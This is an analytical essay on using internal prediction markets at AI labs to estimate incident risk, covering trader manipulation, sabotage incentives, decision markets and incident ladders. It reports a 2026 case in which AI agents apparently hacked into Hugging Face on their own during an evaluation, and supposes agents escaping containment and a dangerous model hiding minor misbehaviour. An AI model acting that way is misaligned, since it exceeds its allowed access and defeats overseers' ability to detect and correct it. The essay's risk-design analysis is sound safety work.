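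An employee who believes the risk is 0.1% can raise the market's estimate from that level to 1% for $90.50. To move it back, a colleague must deposit $23,026, and may not have that much cash even if they own millions of dollars in company stock that they cannot yet sell. If someone wants to raise a false alarm about a rare event, it may therefore last longer than false reassurance would.

Optimists and alarmists can't be relied on to cancel each other out, because the pooled number would depend on how much each group was prepared to spend and who traded last. The number could even be correct without giving managers any information about the evidence.

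### Why manipulators usually lose

In an ordinary prediction market, anyone who pushes the price away from the truth gives someone else a chance to profit. Suppose the true probability is 1% and a manipulator lowers the price to 0.1%. An informed trader can expect to make $141 by raising it back to 1%. To keep the price down, the manipulator must then repeat his trade, which means depositing another $23,026 and expecting to lose another $141. After ten rounds he has tied up about $230,000 and can expect to lose $1,407 to the informed trader.

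Hanson and Oprea (2009) studied this effect in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* by adding a manipulator, who wants the price to be close to some target, to a standard model of financial markets. In that model, some traders are informed, others trade for unrelated reasons, and competing market makers set the price after seeing the total orders. When the other participants are uncertain about the manipulator's target, its average value has no effect on prices, because they expect the average push and allow for it. The unpredictable part of the manipulation makes informed trading more profitable, so more people find it worth paying for information, and the manipulator can thereby make the price more accurate.

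*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) tested manipulation in a laboratory. Subjects traded an asset using partial clues about its value, and in some sessions the experimenters paid some of them extra for higher prices. Those subjects made higher offers, but prices remained as accurate as in the sessions without manipulators. The other subjects adjusted for the bias by changing the prices at which they would trade.

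Both results rely on people who have no stake in the price. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the market makers adjust for the manipulation they expect. The LMSR cannot do this, because it applies the same formula to every order, whoever places it. In the experiment, the subjects without the extra payment corrected the price. At a lab where everyone owns shares, the people who could correct an understated risk would, like the manipulator, lose money if the number rose. The same worry arises at companies with much less at stake, and prices in Google's internal markets leaned towards outcomes that were good for Google.

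Employees who share a stake may still reveal what they know if they expect a colleague to do so. Suppose ten employees have seen the same alarming test, and each would lose $2,200 if the pooled number rose to 1%. If Ana expects the other nine to keep quiet, she does best to keep quiet too, since trading would earn her $141 and cost her $2,200. But if she expects Ben to report the result, she will lose the $2,200 anyway, so she does better to trade first and collect the $141. Everyone staying silent and everyone rushing to trade are both stable outcomes. One colleague who owns no shares and is known for trading on what he knows could be enough to move the group from silence to trading.

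This argument does not apply when only one person has the evidence. If Ana alone has seen the test, nobody can report it before her, and she can keep the number at 0.1% by doing nothing.

### Can other traders allow for a known stake?

Ben might still learn something if he knows that Ana wants a low number. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao, Goldstein and Kash, first published in 2011) analyses this situation. In its basic model, two people trade in turn on an LMSR, and the first also gains from the final price. If everyone knows for certain that she has this incentive, in many cases the market still has an equilibrium that pools all the information. In that equilibrium, she makes a costly trade that earns the other trader's trust.

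The running example shows how such a trade would work. As before, the estimated risk is 1% if Ana's test found the dangerous capability and 0.053% if it didn't. This time Ben, who trades after her, has no evidence of his own. Suppose Ana gains $1,000 if he leaves the number at 0.053% rather than 1%.

If Ana found nothing, her honest report would be 0.053%. Ben has no reason to believe it, because if she had found the capability, the same trade would have an expected cost of only $200. To convince him, she has to lower the price to about one in six million, where the trade would cost her $1,000 if she had found the capability. Ben then believes her and raises the price back to 0.053%. Her exaggeration costs her $37 on average, which Ben earns. If she did find the capability, pretending otherwise would gain her nothing, so she reports 1%, and Ben learns the truth in both cases.

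For a rare event, however, this proof requires a very large deposit. Ana would have to deposit about $87,000 to prove that she was not protecting a gain of $1,000. Each further dollar that she could gain adds about $100 to the deposit, because someone with bad news thinks she has only a 1% chance of losing the money. If Ana stood to gain $440,000, or 1% of the average Anthropic holding, she would have to deposit about $44 million, which is as much as the entire holding.

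Chen and her co-authors also considered a case where the second trader is unsure whether the first has an outside incentive. If the possible incentive is large enough, the first trader can't make any trade that the second will trust, and the market no longer fully separates good news from bad. This seems closer to the situation at a lab. Ben may know that Ana owns shares but not how many, whether she has sold most of them, or whether she would privately like the company to pause. If she lowers the price, he can't tell whether she has found something reassuring or is protecting her wealth. He could avoid being fooled by ignoring her trade, but then the lab would lose whatever she knew.

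### When colleagues act together

A group that coordinates its trades earns in total what one trader would earn for the same change in the probability, because the payments between traders cancel, as Conitzer also notes. Ten colleagues who together raise the probability from 0.1% to a correct 1% expect to share $141, however many trades they make. If they agree to leave it at 0.1%, they give up $141 in total, or about $14 each.

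Their outside stakes do not cancel in this way. Ten staff with average Anthropic holdings would together own about $440 million in shares, so a fall of one part in a million in the share price would cost the group about $440. The group would profit from hiding the risk if raising the estimate would reduce the value of their shares by more than $14 per person.

An explicit agreement to stay silent matters only when each person would lose between $14 and $141 if the risk were reported. The only person able to report it would keep quiet without an agreement if the loss were above $141, and the group would do better to trade if the loss were below $14. In between, the ten gain by staying silent together, but each would gain more by breaking the agreement and taking the $141. The agreement is therefore fragile unless members can see who traded, or a manager makes it known that he doesn't want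 the number to move.

Coordination between colleagues can also help reveal what they know. If Ana knows about a dangerous capability and Ben knows about a broken safeguard, each has a reason to let the other trade first. If they agreed to share the winnings, they could compare notes and trade on both facts right away. A ban on discussing trades would prevent this as well as collusion, and it would be hard to enforce among people whose job is to discuss risks. The danger of coordination comes from what the group has at stake outside the market.

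### Would a bigger reward, anonymity or outsiders help?

The lab could try to offset its employees' outside stakes with a larger subsidy. If a higher number would cost someone $440,000, b would have to be about $31 million to make the expected reward for raising the probability from 0.1% to 1% equal that loss. The lab could then lose up to $216 million, which a company worth more than a trillion dollars could afford. But Ana would win $72 million if a catastrophe happened, and hardly anyone would want to give that incentive to the people who test dangerous models.

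Anonymity addresses career risk more directly. If managers can't see who traded, they can't reward reassuring trades or punish alarming ones. Anonymity also makes collusion harder, because members of a group can't tell which of them broke the agreement. But if only five people have seen a test result and the price jumps that afternoon, managers can guess that one of the five traded. Someone must also know whom to pay if the incident happens. And anonymity doesn't change the incentive that equity creates, because the share price would fall by the same amount whether or not anyone knew who had traded.

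Hiding names would also make it harder to allow for traders' outside stakes. Ben needs to know what Ana stands to gain before he can decide how much weight to give her trade. The market could keep names secret but show roughly how much company stock each trader owns, with "none" as one of the categories. In a small team this might identify people anyway, so the lab would have to choose between protecting Ana's anonymity and helping Ben interpret her trade.

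Outside participants offer the best protection against a stake that all employees share. Someone who holds no shares in the company has no reason to pass up $141. If outsiders see the same test results as the staff, employees can no longer keep the number down by staying quiet, and those who expect an outsider to trade have a reason to trade first. The lab should choose outsiders for their access to evidence as much as for their forecasting skill. An outsider who knows only what the company has published cannot make up for Ana's silence about an unpublished test.

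The lab controls outsiders' access, so those who hope to be invited back have a stake in its goodwill. Outsiders also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI used to encourage its safety staff to draw on independent organisations, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. If employees come to think they could lose their jobs over such contacts, outsiders will receive less of the evidence they need to be useful.

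Having an independent body run the market would help protect traders from pressure by managers. That body could hold the deposits and the subsidy, keep the record of traders' identities, and publish the number on dates fixed in advance. The lab then couldn't look up who had made an alarming trade, close the market early or ask traders to reconsider. Anthropic's messages to five of its survey respondents, however innocent, show how easily a company that runs its own poll can influence the answers.

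A court could still obtain the records if an outside administrator held them, and the administrator might hand them over more readily than the lab would. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted documents. Employees might trust a market more if the company could not suppress its results, but that would also give the company's lawyers a reason to advise against paying for it.

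## What if traders can affect the incident, or the number triggers a decision?

The people who test, secure and deploy an AI developer's models can influence whether an incident happens. After raising the probability from 0.1% to 1%, Ana gains $23,026 if an incident happens and loses $90.50 if it doesn't, so each percentage point she could add to the risk is worth $231 to her. Making an incident certain would be worth about $23,000. Ben, who lowered the number to 0.5%, has only a weak incentive to prevent an incident. He already thinks one is very unlikely, so making it impossible would be worth about $35 to him on average.

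Neglecting a flaw is easier than sabotage. Suppose Ana could repair the flaw she found and bring the risk back down from 1% to 0.1%. Repairing it while she holds her shares would cost her $208 on average. If the price is still 1%, she could sell the shares first and get her $90.50 back, but she would earn nothing for finding the flaw.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, gave what they believed was the first formal analysis of traders influencing the outcomes they bet on. In their model, employees with different prior beliefs bet on an event, such as a project finishing on time, and each can pay to shift its log-odds up or down. Each employee pushes the odds towards his own bet, so their efforts partly cancel and some of the spending is wasted.

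The efforts don't cancel completely, because people try harder to affect the outcome the further their belief is from the price. If two equally risk-averse traders put the probability at 10% and 0.1%, the price in this model is about 1%. The trader betting on the event is nine percentage points from the price, and the other is less than one point away. So when an event is rare, the trader betting on it tries harder, and the market makes the event more likely overall.

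This result assumes that raising the probability of an incident costs a trader as much as lowering it. But in a lab, the employer pays people to prevent incidents and the law punishes those who cause them. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who bet on their own project under a quadratic market scoring rule while choosing how hard to work on it. When the outside cost or reward for hard work lay within a certain range, they worked as hard as they would have without the market and reported honestly. When effort had no outside cost or reward, the market could change their behaviour. The model covers only two people and at most four rounds, but it is a reason to check whether staff already have strong enough incentives to prevent an incident.

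### How large is the prize for causing harm?

The loss bound caps traders' combined winnings from the sponsor at $69,078. One person could win two-thirds of that by raising the price from 0.1% to 10%, which takes a deposit of $1,044. But the bound doesn't limit what traders can win from one another. If a colleague lowers the price again, a saboteur can buy more shares, and the colleague's deposit will cover the extra winnings. The lab could prevent this by limiting how many Yes shares each person may hold. A limit of 23,116 would still allow Ana's honest trade.

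An employee with $44 million in company stock, the average at Anthropic when it went public, would lose $69,078 if the share price fell by 0.16%. Someone with no shares but a job worth $1 million to them would lose as much, on average, from a 7% chance of dismissal. Neither figure includes prison or the harm to other people. With b = $10,000, the market therefore gives anyone who could cause a catastrophe little extra reason to do so.

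That would change if the lab raised b enough to offset its employees' shareholdings, since Ana would then stand to win $72 million from an incident. Her shares give her a reason to keep quiet, but also a reason not to cause harm. Outsiders without shares are more likely to report honestly but lack that deterrent, although most would also have less power to cause an incident. The incentives also change if the question concerns a minor failure, which an employee could cause with little harm to himself or anyone else.

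### Paying people to prefer safety

Shi, Conitzer and Guo looked for payment rules that never reward a trader for harming the sponsor, and called such rules principal-aligned (*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, 2009). In the basic set-up, as Chen and Pennock describe it, the sponsor's preferences are known and each person trades only once, which rules out bluffing.

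On the incident question, a principal-aligned rule must never leave a trader better off after an incident than without one. The lab could achieve this by paying a bonus if no incident occurs. The bonus doesn't depend on what anyone reports, so it doesn't distort the reports. The bonus would have to be at least $23,116 to cancel Ana's financial interest in an incident.

The lab would have to offer the same bonus to everyone who might make her trade. With ten employees and a rule that nobody may raise the price above 1%, the bonuses would come to about $231,000. Without them, the lab could lose at most $23,026. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of any principal-aligned mechanism relative to an unprotected one grows in proportion to the number of traders. They find a similar overpayment when the sponsor's preferences are uncertain or traders can take only certain actions.

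The lab would also pay these bonuses in almost every year, whereas it would pay the $23,026 only after an incident. A higher limit on the price would require larger bonuses, such as $69,068 per person for a limit of 50%. With no limit, no finite bonus would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Employees whose shares would lose value after an incident already have a similar incentive, so the lab would need to consider the bonus mainly for people who own little or no stock.

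### When a warning defeats itself

Even if nobody would cause an incident to win a bet, a trader can lose money by giving a useful warning. Suppose the lab promises to install a safeguard if the pooled number reaches 1%, and the safeguard would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%. If Ana raises the number to 1%, the lab installs the safeguard, and the incident she has bet on becomes a tenth as likely. She then expects to lose $67, whereas she would have expected to gain $141 if the lab had not acted.

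She can avoid the loss by raising the number only to 0.99%. The lab then does nothing, the risk stays at 1%, and she keeps almost exactly her original expected profit of $141. No number she could report would be accurate, because anything below 1% leaves the risk at 1% and anything from 1% upwards reduces it to 0.1%.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studies forecasts that change the probability they describe. For example, a forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy goods early, pushing prices up. The paper shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events through their forecasts, and constructs a class of rules that avoids this.

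A more gradual response would at least give Ana a correct number to report. Suppose the lab takes more precautions as the number rises, so that the risk falls steadily from 1% when the market shows zero to 0.1% when it shows 1%. A report of 0.53% would then be correct, because it would lead to precautions that leave the risk at 0.53%. But Ana would expect to earn $45 from that report and $61 from her most profitable one, 0.33%, which would leave the actual risk at 0.70%. The logarithmic rule still pays her to understate the danger, even though she owns no shares and has no career to protect.

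Even a correct 0.53% would be easy to misread. A manager might see a moderate risk and cancel the precautions that keep it moderate.

Traders who also care about the decision itself create another distortion. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) considers a city that uses experts' estimates of flood risk to decide how much to spend on barriers. Some experts own property that the barriers would devalue, and others have ties to construction companies. If the decision responds to the estimates at all, no finite budget for paying the experts can guarantee the same decision that honest estimates would have produced.

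When spending rises in proportion to the average estimate, the smallest distortion that the city can guarantee grows with the experts' combined stake in the decision and with the square of how steeply spending responds to the estimates. It shrinks as the payment budget or the number of experts grows. Adding shareholding colleagues to a lab's market would help little, because each would also add to the combined stake.

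Halving the steepness of the response would cut that distortion to a quarter. A rule that halts a release at exactly 1% is about as steep as possible, since a tiny trade can change the decision. Requiring more tests as the number rises would be safer, but the lab would respond less to a good warning. Wüthrich and colleagues show that, for decision rules made of straight-line segments, a sponsor can nearly minimize the distortion by concentrating its payments where the decision is most sensitive.

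### Bets that count only if the lab goes ahead

The lab could also make the bets conditional on its decision. It could run one market on the probability of an incident if it releases the model now and another if it waits for the safeguard. After choosing, it would cancel all bets on the rejected option and return the deposits. Hanson proposed such decision markets in 1999.

The cancellations are unavoidable because nobody can observe what would have happened under the option not taken. A year without an incident after a delay doesn't show that an immediate release would have been safe.

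Conditional bets would remove Ana's expected loss of $67. If she raised the risk of immediate release to 1% and the lab delayed, she would get her $90.50 back. The number would also reflect only the danger of releasing, not the effect of a delay. But she would earn nothing for preventing a dangerous release, and she would still earn $141 if she stopped at 0.99% and let the release go ahead.

A trader could profit by misrepresenting an option she wants the decision-maker to reject. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the correct figures are 70% and 80% can improve only the forecast for A, and she will earn money for that only if the manager hires A. She therefore raises A's number to 70%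 and lowers B's below that. The manager hires A, and the market cancels her false bet on B, so she loses nothing on it.

Suppose a lab is choosing between two safeguards, and the market puts the risk of an incident at 1% with a filter and 0.2% with a monitor. Ana knows that the correct figure for the filter is 0.5%. An honest correction would earn her nothing, because the lab would still choose the monitor. If she also raised the monitor's number to 0.6%, the lab would choose the filter, and she would expect to make $15. This would more than double the risk of a catastrophe, from 0.2% to 0.5%. The false bet would require a $40 deposit, which she would get back because the monitor's market would be cancelled. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* makes the general point that bets in a cancelled market have no financial effect, so manipulation there can be free.

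Conditional prices can mislead managers even when everyone is honest. If managers release models only after reassuring private tests, traders will treat a release as good news and lower the estimated risk given release. Managers can't use that estimate to judge what would happen if they released a model after a worrying test. Managers could reduce this problem by trading on their own information before the decision.

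### Why would the lab have to choose at random?

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honesty the best policy in a decision market if the decision maker always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the result, finding that a decision market can reward honesty for someone who trades only once if and only if every option always has some chance of being chosen.

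Suppose the lab would never release a model after a warning. Two employees who disagree only about the danger of releasing it would then expect the same payment for any given report, because the lab would never test their beliefs about that danger. No payment rule could therefore make each of them strictly prefer to report those beliefs truthfully.

If every option has some chance of being chosen, the lab can correct the incentive by dividing each payment by the chance of the option it took. An option with a 1% chance would pay 100 times the usual amount, 1% of the time. Ana would then expect to earn $141 for her warning, whatever effect it had on the decision. The next table works through this example, in which she raises the estimated risk of release from 0.1% to 1%, with b = $10,000.

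| Chance of release despite the warning | Ana's gain if the lab releases and an incident follows | Ana's loss if the lab releases and no incident follows | Most the sponsor could lose on the release market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $230,259 | $905 | $690,776 |
| 1% | $2.3 million | $9,050 | $6.9 million |
| 0.1% | $23 million | $90,498 | $69 million |

The sponsor's possible loss grows without limit as the chance of release approaches zero. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the smallest chance that a budget can cover. With a $1 million budget, the lab would have to keep at least a 2.3% chance of release after Ana's warning. The larger payments would also make sabotage more attractive. If a release with a 1% chance went ahead, someone holding Ana's bet could win $2.3 million by causing an incident.

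Randomising may be acceptable when the worst result is a late project. Here, a random draw could require the lab to release a model that its own staff consider dangerous. With a 2.3% chance of release and a 1% risk of catastrophe if the model is released, the draw would create about a one in 4,300 chance of catastrophe. The lab would also have to explain to a court or a regulator why it released the model.

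Employees would probably doubt that managers would honour such a draw, and if they did, they would have no incentive to be honest. Chen and colleagues call randomising "simply not credible behavior", even in their example of a manager who might have to hire the slower developer. A lab could reasonably randomise between two safeguards it considers equally acceptable, but not between a safe option and an unsafe one.

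### Can a lab get honest advice without a lottery?

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a simpler request, in which one expert recommends an action and predicts only its outcome, and the decision maker takes the advice. They ask which payment rules lead the expert to report both the recommendation and the prediction honestly. Under this approach, the lab wouldn't need to randomise its decision, but it would get no dependable number for the rejected option. It would also have to choose one expert, which the market was meant to avoid.

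*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) makes two or more forecasters compete, so that whatever one gains, the others lose. This removes their incentive to influence the decision, so the decision maker can simply choose the option they prefer. If Ana and Ben know the same things, neither can expect to beat the other under any option, so neither gains by steering the lab towards one.

However, if Ana alone has seen the alarming test, she could expect to beat Ben on the question of release, but only if the release went ahead. She might therefore understate the danger again. The contest also lacks the subsidy that makes a market scoring rule worth joining, so the lab would have to pay people a fixed fee to take part or make it part of their job.

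### Do managers make better decisions with a market?

Dianat and Siemroth (2021), in *Improving decisions with market information*, tested this in a laboratory experiment. Some participants played workers who had information about the state of a project and could reveal it by trading in a corporate prediction market. Others played managers, whose best decision depended on that state. The researchers compared two market designs, one of which should have worked better in theory, and varied whether they advised participants on how the market was meant to work.

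Without advice, managers made worse decisions under the theoretically better design. With advice, their decisions improved and were about equally good under both designs, even though the theoretically better one produced more accurate prices. The experiment suggests that a lab should explain its market to both traders and managers before relying on the number, but it doesn't show how employees would behave when a warning could delay their own company's product.

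Managers also have to trust the price. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers made too little use of the information in prices when some traders were manipulators. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none. A lab's managers would have reason to suspect it, because they would know that their staff owned shares and that a high number could stop a release. They might dismiss an honest warning as an attempt to influence them.

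## Can a market pay out on a catastrophe, and what could be traded instead?

Every bet described so far assumes that the winner can collect and spend the money. Suppose the bet is on whether an AI system will cause human extinction this year. A Yes share would pay $1 only when nobody was left to spend it, so it is worth nothing even to someone certain of extinction. A No share pays in every future that its owner lives to see. A trader who cared only about money would therefore sell Yes shares at any price above zero, whether he put the probability at 0.001% or at 50%.

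*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out that the same problem can arise inside an ordinary firm. Suppose a manager asks an employee for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay her for accuracy when the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm wouldn't pay her, so she does best to report zero.

Most disasters would leave money with some value. Let s be what a dollar promised after an incident is worth to a trader, relative to a dollar promised if there is no incident, allowing for the risk that nobody keeps the promise. If he believes the probability is p, his risk-adjusted probability, the price at which he stops trading, is

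ps / (ps + 1 − p).

| What the trader expects after an incident | s | Price if he believes 1% | Price if he believes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment, and money buys as much as before | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| An even chance that whoever owes him is insolvent | 0.5 | 0.50% | 5.3% |
| One chance in ten of collecting and spending the money | 0.1 | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| No use for money | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, a trader who believes the probability is 1% has almost no reason to move the price from its opening value of 0.1%. Company shares bias the price in the opposite direction. The employee who stopped at 1.98% because an incident would halve his wealth would stop at 1% if he also saw an even chance of not being paid. The price would then match his belief, but only because the two biases happen to cancel.

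The price in a market on extinction probably wouldn't fall to zero. With b = $10,000, lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01% requires a deposit of $23,026 and earns about $9. Few people would bother, so the price would stay near its opening value and mostly reflect the managers' own estimate.

### At what severity does this begin to matter?

If the lab pays winners from its own funds, it may be unable to pay them after an incident that bankrupts it or leads a court to freeze its assets. The lab can avoid this by giving an outside body the whole $69,078 before trading opens. That doesn't help if the incident closes banks and courts, or kills many of the traders.

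The legal threshold for a catastrophe is far below that level. SB 53, California's September 2025 law on advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. After such an event, nearly all the traders would be alive and their banks would be open. For a rare event, the price falls roughly in proportion to s, so a 10% chance of being unable to use the money would turn a belief of 1% into a price of about 0.9%. That error is small compared with the effect of b, which can make ten people who all believe 1% settle at 0.22%. Payout becomes the main problem only for incidents that threaten the working of society.

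### Waiting for the money

Long waits reduce the value of both Yes and No shares. Suppose the question covers ten years and a safe investment pays 4% a year. A trader who thinks the probability is 1% would pay at most 0.68 cents for a Yes share. She would pay at most 67 cents for a No share, so she would lower the Yes price only if it were above 33%. At any price in between, she would do better to keep her money in the safe investment. If the question covered one year, she would not trade at Yes prices between 0.96% and 4.8%.

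The gap is lopsided because No shares on a rare event cost much more than Yes shares, and it allows the price to stay too high. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, describes a theory by Antweiler that predicts this pull towards 50%, and data that fit the theory. Page and Clemen studied 1,787 markets on the Intrade exchange and found that unlikely events were overpriced when they were far in the future.

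Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open bets. Maresca tested this in simulated markets with language models as traders. Extending the horizon from four days to two years biased prices by 0.72 percentage points, much less than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen found. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%. A lab could hold deposits in an interest-bearing account and pass the interest on at no cost to itself. However, a bias of 0.72 points could still obscure the answer to the incident question, since it is seven times the opening probability.

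### A ladder of smaller incidents

A lab that can't price the worst outcome could ask about smaller incidents that might have the same causes. The questions would be in order of severity, with criteria that an outsider could apply. Choosing those criteria is hard, as a real incident shows.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI technology had hacked into Hugging Face on its own, and called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). The AI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

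Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. The law defines catastrophic risk and also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has lower thresholds. For example, companies that sign it agree to report a single death and serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. A ladder could combine these thresholds with two lower ones that the lab writes itself.

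| Question: will this happen during the year? | Source of the threshold | Would the break-in count? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent runs commands outside the environment assigned to it | The lab | Yes |
| An agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers | The lab | Yes |
| A model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | EU code | Probably, depending on the meaning of "serious" |
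| A loss of control causes death or bodily injury | SB 53 | No |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | SB 53 | No |

A market on only the last two questions would have registered no event in July 2026. The lower questions would have paid the people who predicted the attack. They would also resolve often enough to show which traders forecast well. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists later incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, so the questions could cover several companies. The drawback is that an employee can cause a minor incident to win a bet more easily than a major one.

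Legal definitions may also change while people hold bets on them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it a mistake that the law didn't cover the attack. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The lab should therefore copy the law's wording into the question on the day trading opens, rather than cite the law and let later amendments change the question.

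### Who decides what happened?

Traders are paid according to what the judge announces, so they try to predict the announcement. Suppose the true probability of an incident in a given year is 0.1%, and the judge never misses one but wrongly announces an incident in 1% of the years without one. The correct price is then 1.1%, and most of it reflects the judge's mistakes.

Even a careful judge may find it hard to apply the criteria. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a test in which a single language model settled 99.7% of sports questions correctly, but only 84–85% of questions about politics and cryptocurrency. A question about whether an agent was "under control" is probably more like the political questions than the sports ones.

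The judge also needs evidence that the lab may prefer to keep private. Suppose a lab has recorded 60 losses of control over its agents but publicly disclosed only 20, and employees are betting on whether there were at least 50. A judge who relied on public statements would answer no, so an employee who knew about the undisclosed incidents would lose money by betting on the truth.

The lab's managers have the records, but they also have shares and a legal position to protect. A court is independent but slow. California opened its investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued in November, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reported, and a verdict could take years. The state is also a party to the case,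 so its account of the harm isn't neutral.

A better judge would be an outside panel that the lab names before trading opens and cannot replace afterwards, with a contractual right to see logs and interview staff. If full investigations are too expensive, the panel could investigate a random one in ten questions and multiply the payments by ten. Lehmann notes that proper scoring rules still reward honesty when the answer might not be checked. Random checks work for traders who are indifferent to risk, but they would make the rewards even more like lottery prizes.

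### Linking the questions

The lab can get closer to estimating the large risks by asking how likely each step is to lead to the next. Suppose the market gives a 20% chance of a containment failure, meaning that an agent escapes the limits set for it, and a 0.5% chance of large harm if that happens. If large harm can happen only after a containment failure, its probability is 20% × 0.5%, or 0.1%.

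Ana has no view on how often containment will fail, but she thinks the chance of large harm after a failure is 5%. With b = $10,000, betting on this would have three possible results:

- She wins $23,026 if containment fails and large harm follows.
- She loses $463 if containment fails without large harm.
- She neither wins nor loses if containment holds.

Ana expects to make $142. The probability of large harm rises to 1%, and the probability of a containment failure stays at 20%. The condition here is an event rather than a decision by managers, so she can't cancel her bet by persuading them to choose differently.

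Hanson proved that the LMSR leaves the probability of the condition unchanged, and the price formula shows why. The price of an outcome is exp(shares/b) divided by the sum of that expression over all outcomes. Ana swaps shares in one outcome for shares in another without paying any cash, so the cost function and the sum both stay the same. The price of an outcome therefore changes only if she gains or loses shares in it. Her trade doesn't change the number of shares in the outcome where containment holds, so its price stays at 80%.

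Only the logarithmic rule has this property. In outline, requiring every swap between two outcomes to leave all other prices unchanged determines how each price responds to each purchase, apart from one constant, 1/b. Under the quadratic rule, Ana's bet would raise the probability of a containment failure from 20% to about 20.4%, even though she knows nothing about it. The LMSR also preserves other relationships that a bettor hasn't bet on. If the prices imply that the release date is irrelevant to the harm once containment has failed, they still imply it after Ana's bet.

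A single market on both events costs no more than two separate markets with the same b. Hanson again argues this from entropy. The uncertainty about two events together can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties about each, because learning about one may reveal something about the other.

| | Largest possible loss | Worst-case expected loss, for a sponsor who believes the opening probabilities |
|---|---|---|
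| Separate markets on failure and large harm | $85,172 | $5,083 |
| One joint market | $69,078 | $5,067 |

The sponsor could lose more with separate markets because, after large harm, it would pay once for the news that containment had failed and again for news of the harm. If the events were independent and both opened at even odds, a joint market would save the sponsor nothing. Moshrefi and colleagues give the largest loss in that case as b ln 2 per event for both joint and separate markets.

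Joint markets on many events can be too hard to compute. A ladder of severity levels largely avoids this if an incident at one level also counts as an incident at every milder level, because the market then needs only one outcome for each highest level reached. Five levels give six outcomes, including no incident, while five unrelated yes-or-no questions give 32.

### What small incidents leave out

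Nobody can profit from a bet on extinction, even one conditional on a billion-dollar incident, because nobody would be left to collect. The lab therefore has to judge for itself how often such an incident would lead to something far worse. If the market price implies a 0.1% chance of a billion-dollar incident, and the lab thinks between 0.1% and 10% of such incidents would do so, the final estimate lies between one in a million and one in ten thousand.

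Small incidents may not narrow this range much. If each containment failure had a 3.7% chance of causing large harm, a lab would still have about a one in twenty chance of going through 80 failures without large harm.

Extrapolating from the cost of small incidents is just as uncertain. If incidents that cost ten times as much are a tenth as common, trillion-dollar incidents are a million times rarer than million-dollar ones, but if they are a third as common, the factor is only 729. The questions about smaller incidents can help show which pattern holds among those incidents, but not whether it continues for larger ones.

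Large incidents may also have different causes from small ones. Staff repair the weaknesses that small incidents reveal, so a large incident may come from a weakness that never caused a small one. A model capable of great harm might also avoid minor misbehaviour that would give it away. In that case, the price of contracts on small incidents could fall while the danger of large ones rises.

### Paying people without waiting for the outcome

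For the last step, the lab could pay people according to how their answers compare with those of their colleagues. The classic method is peer prediction, which Miller and co-authors proposed in 2005. Ana reports what she saw, and the sponsor calculates how likely this makes each possible report from Ben. It then pays Ana the score of that prediction when Ben reports. As Wang and Yu write it, if Ana reports x and Ben reports y, she receives

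S(P(· | x), y),

where S is a proper scoring rule and P(· | x) is the probability of each of Ben's reports given hers. If Ben is honest, Ana's best prediction of his report is the one based on what she really saw, so she should be honest too.

The sponsor must already know how the two reports are related, which is hard for an event that has never happened. The incentive is also weak when the event is rare. In the earlier example, Ana's and Ben's tests each raise an alarm half the time when an incident is coming and about 5% of the time otherwise. If Ana's test raises an alarm, the chance that Ben's does too rises only from 5.0% to 5.4%, because both alarms are probably false. With b = $10,000 and a logarithmic score, reporting her alarm earns her only $1.87 more, on average, than hiding it.

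People can also coordinate on false answers. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and co-authors in which participants quickly learned to give matching, untruthful reports that paid more. People who received a fixed payment were more honest.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests the simpler method of dividing skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends adding measures of this kind to ordinary accuracy scores for questions about existential risk.

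Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. Forecasters who used it were about as accurate as those paid by a proper scoring rule, and both groups did better than a control group. But Lehmann points out that participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate team of proven forecasters, whom they may have trusted more than themselves. A lab's staff might not trust each other's forecasts as much.

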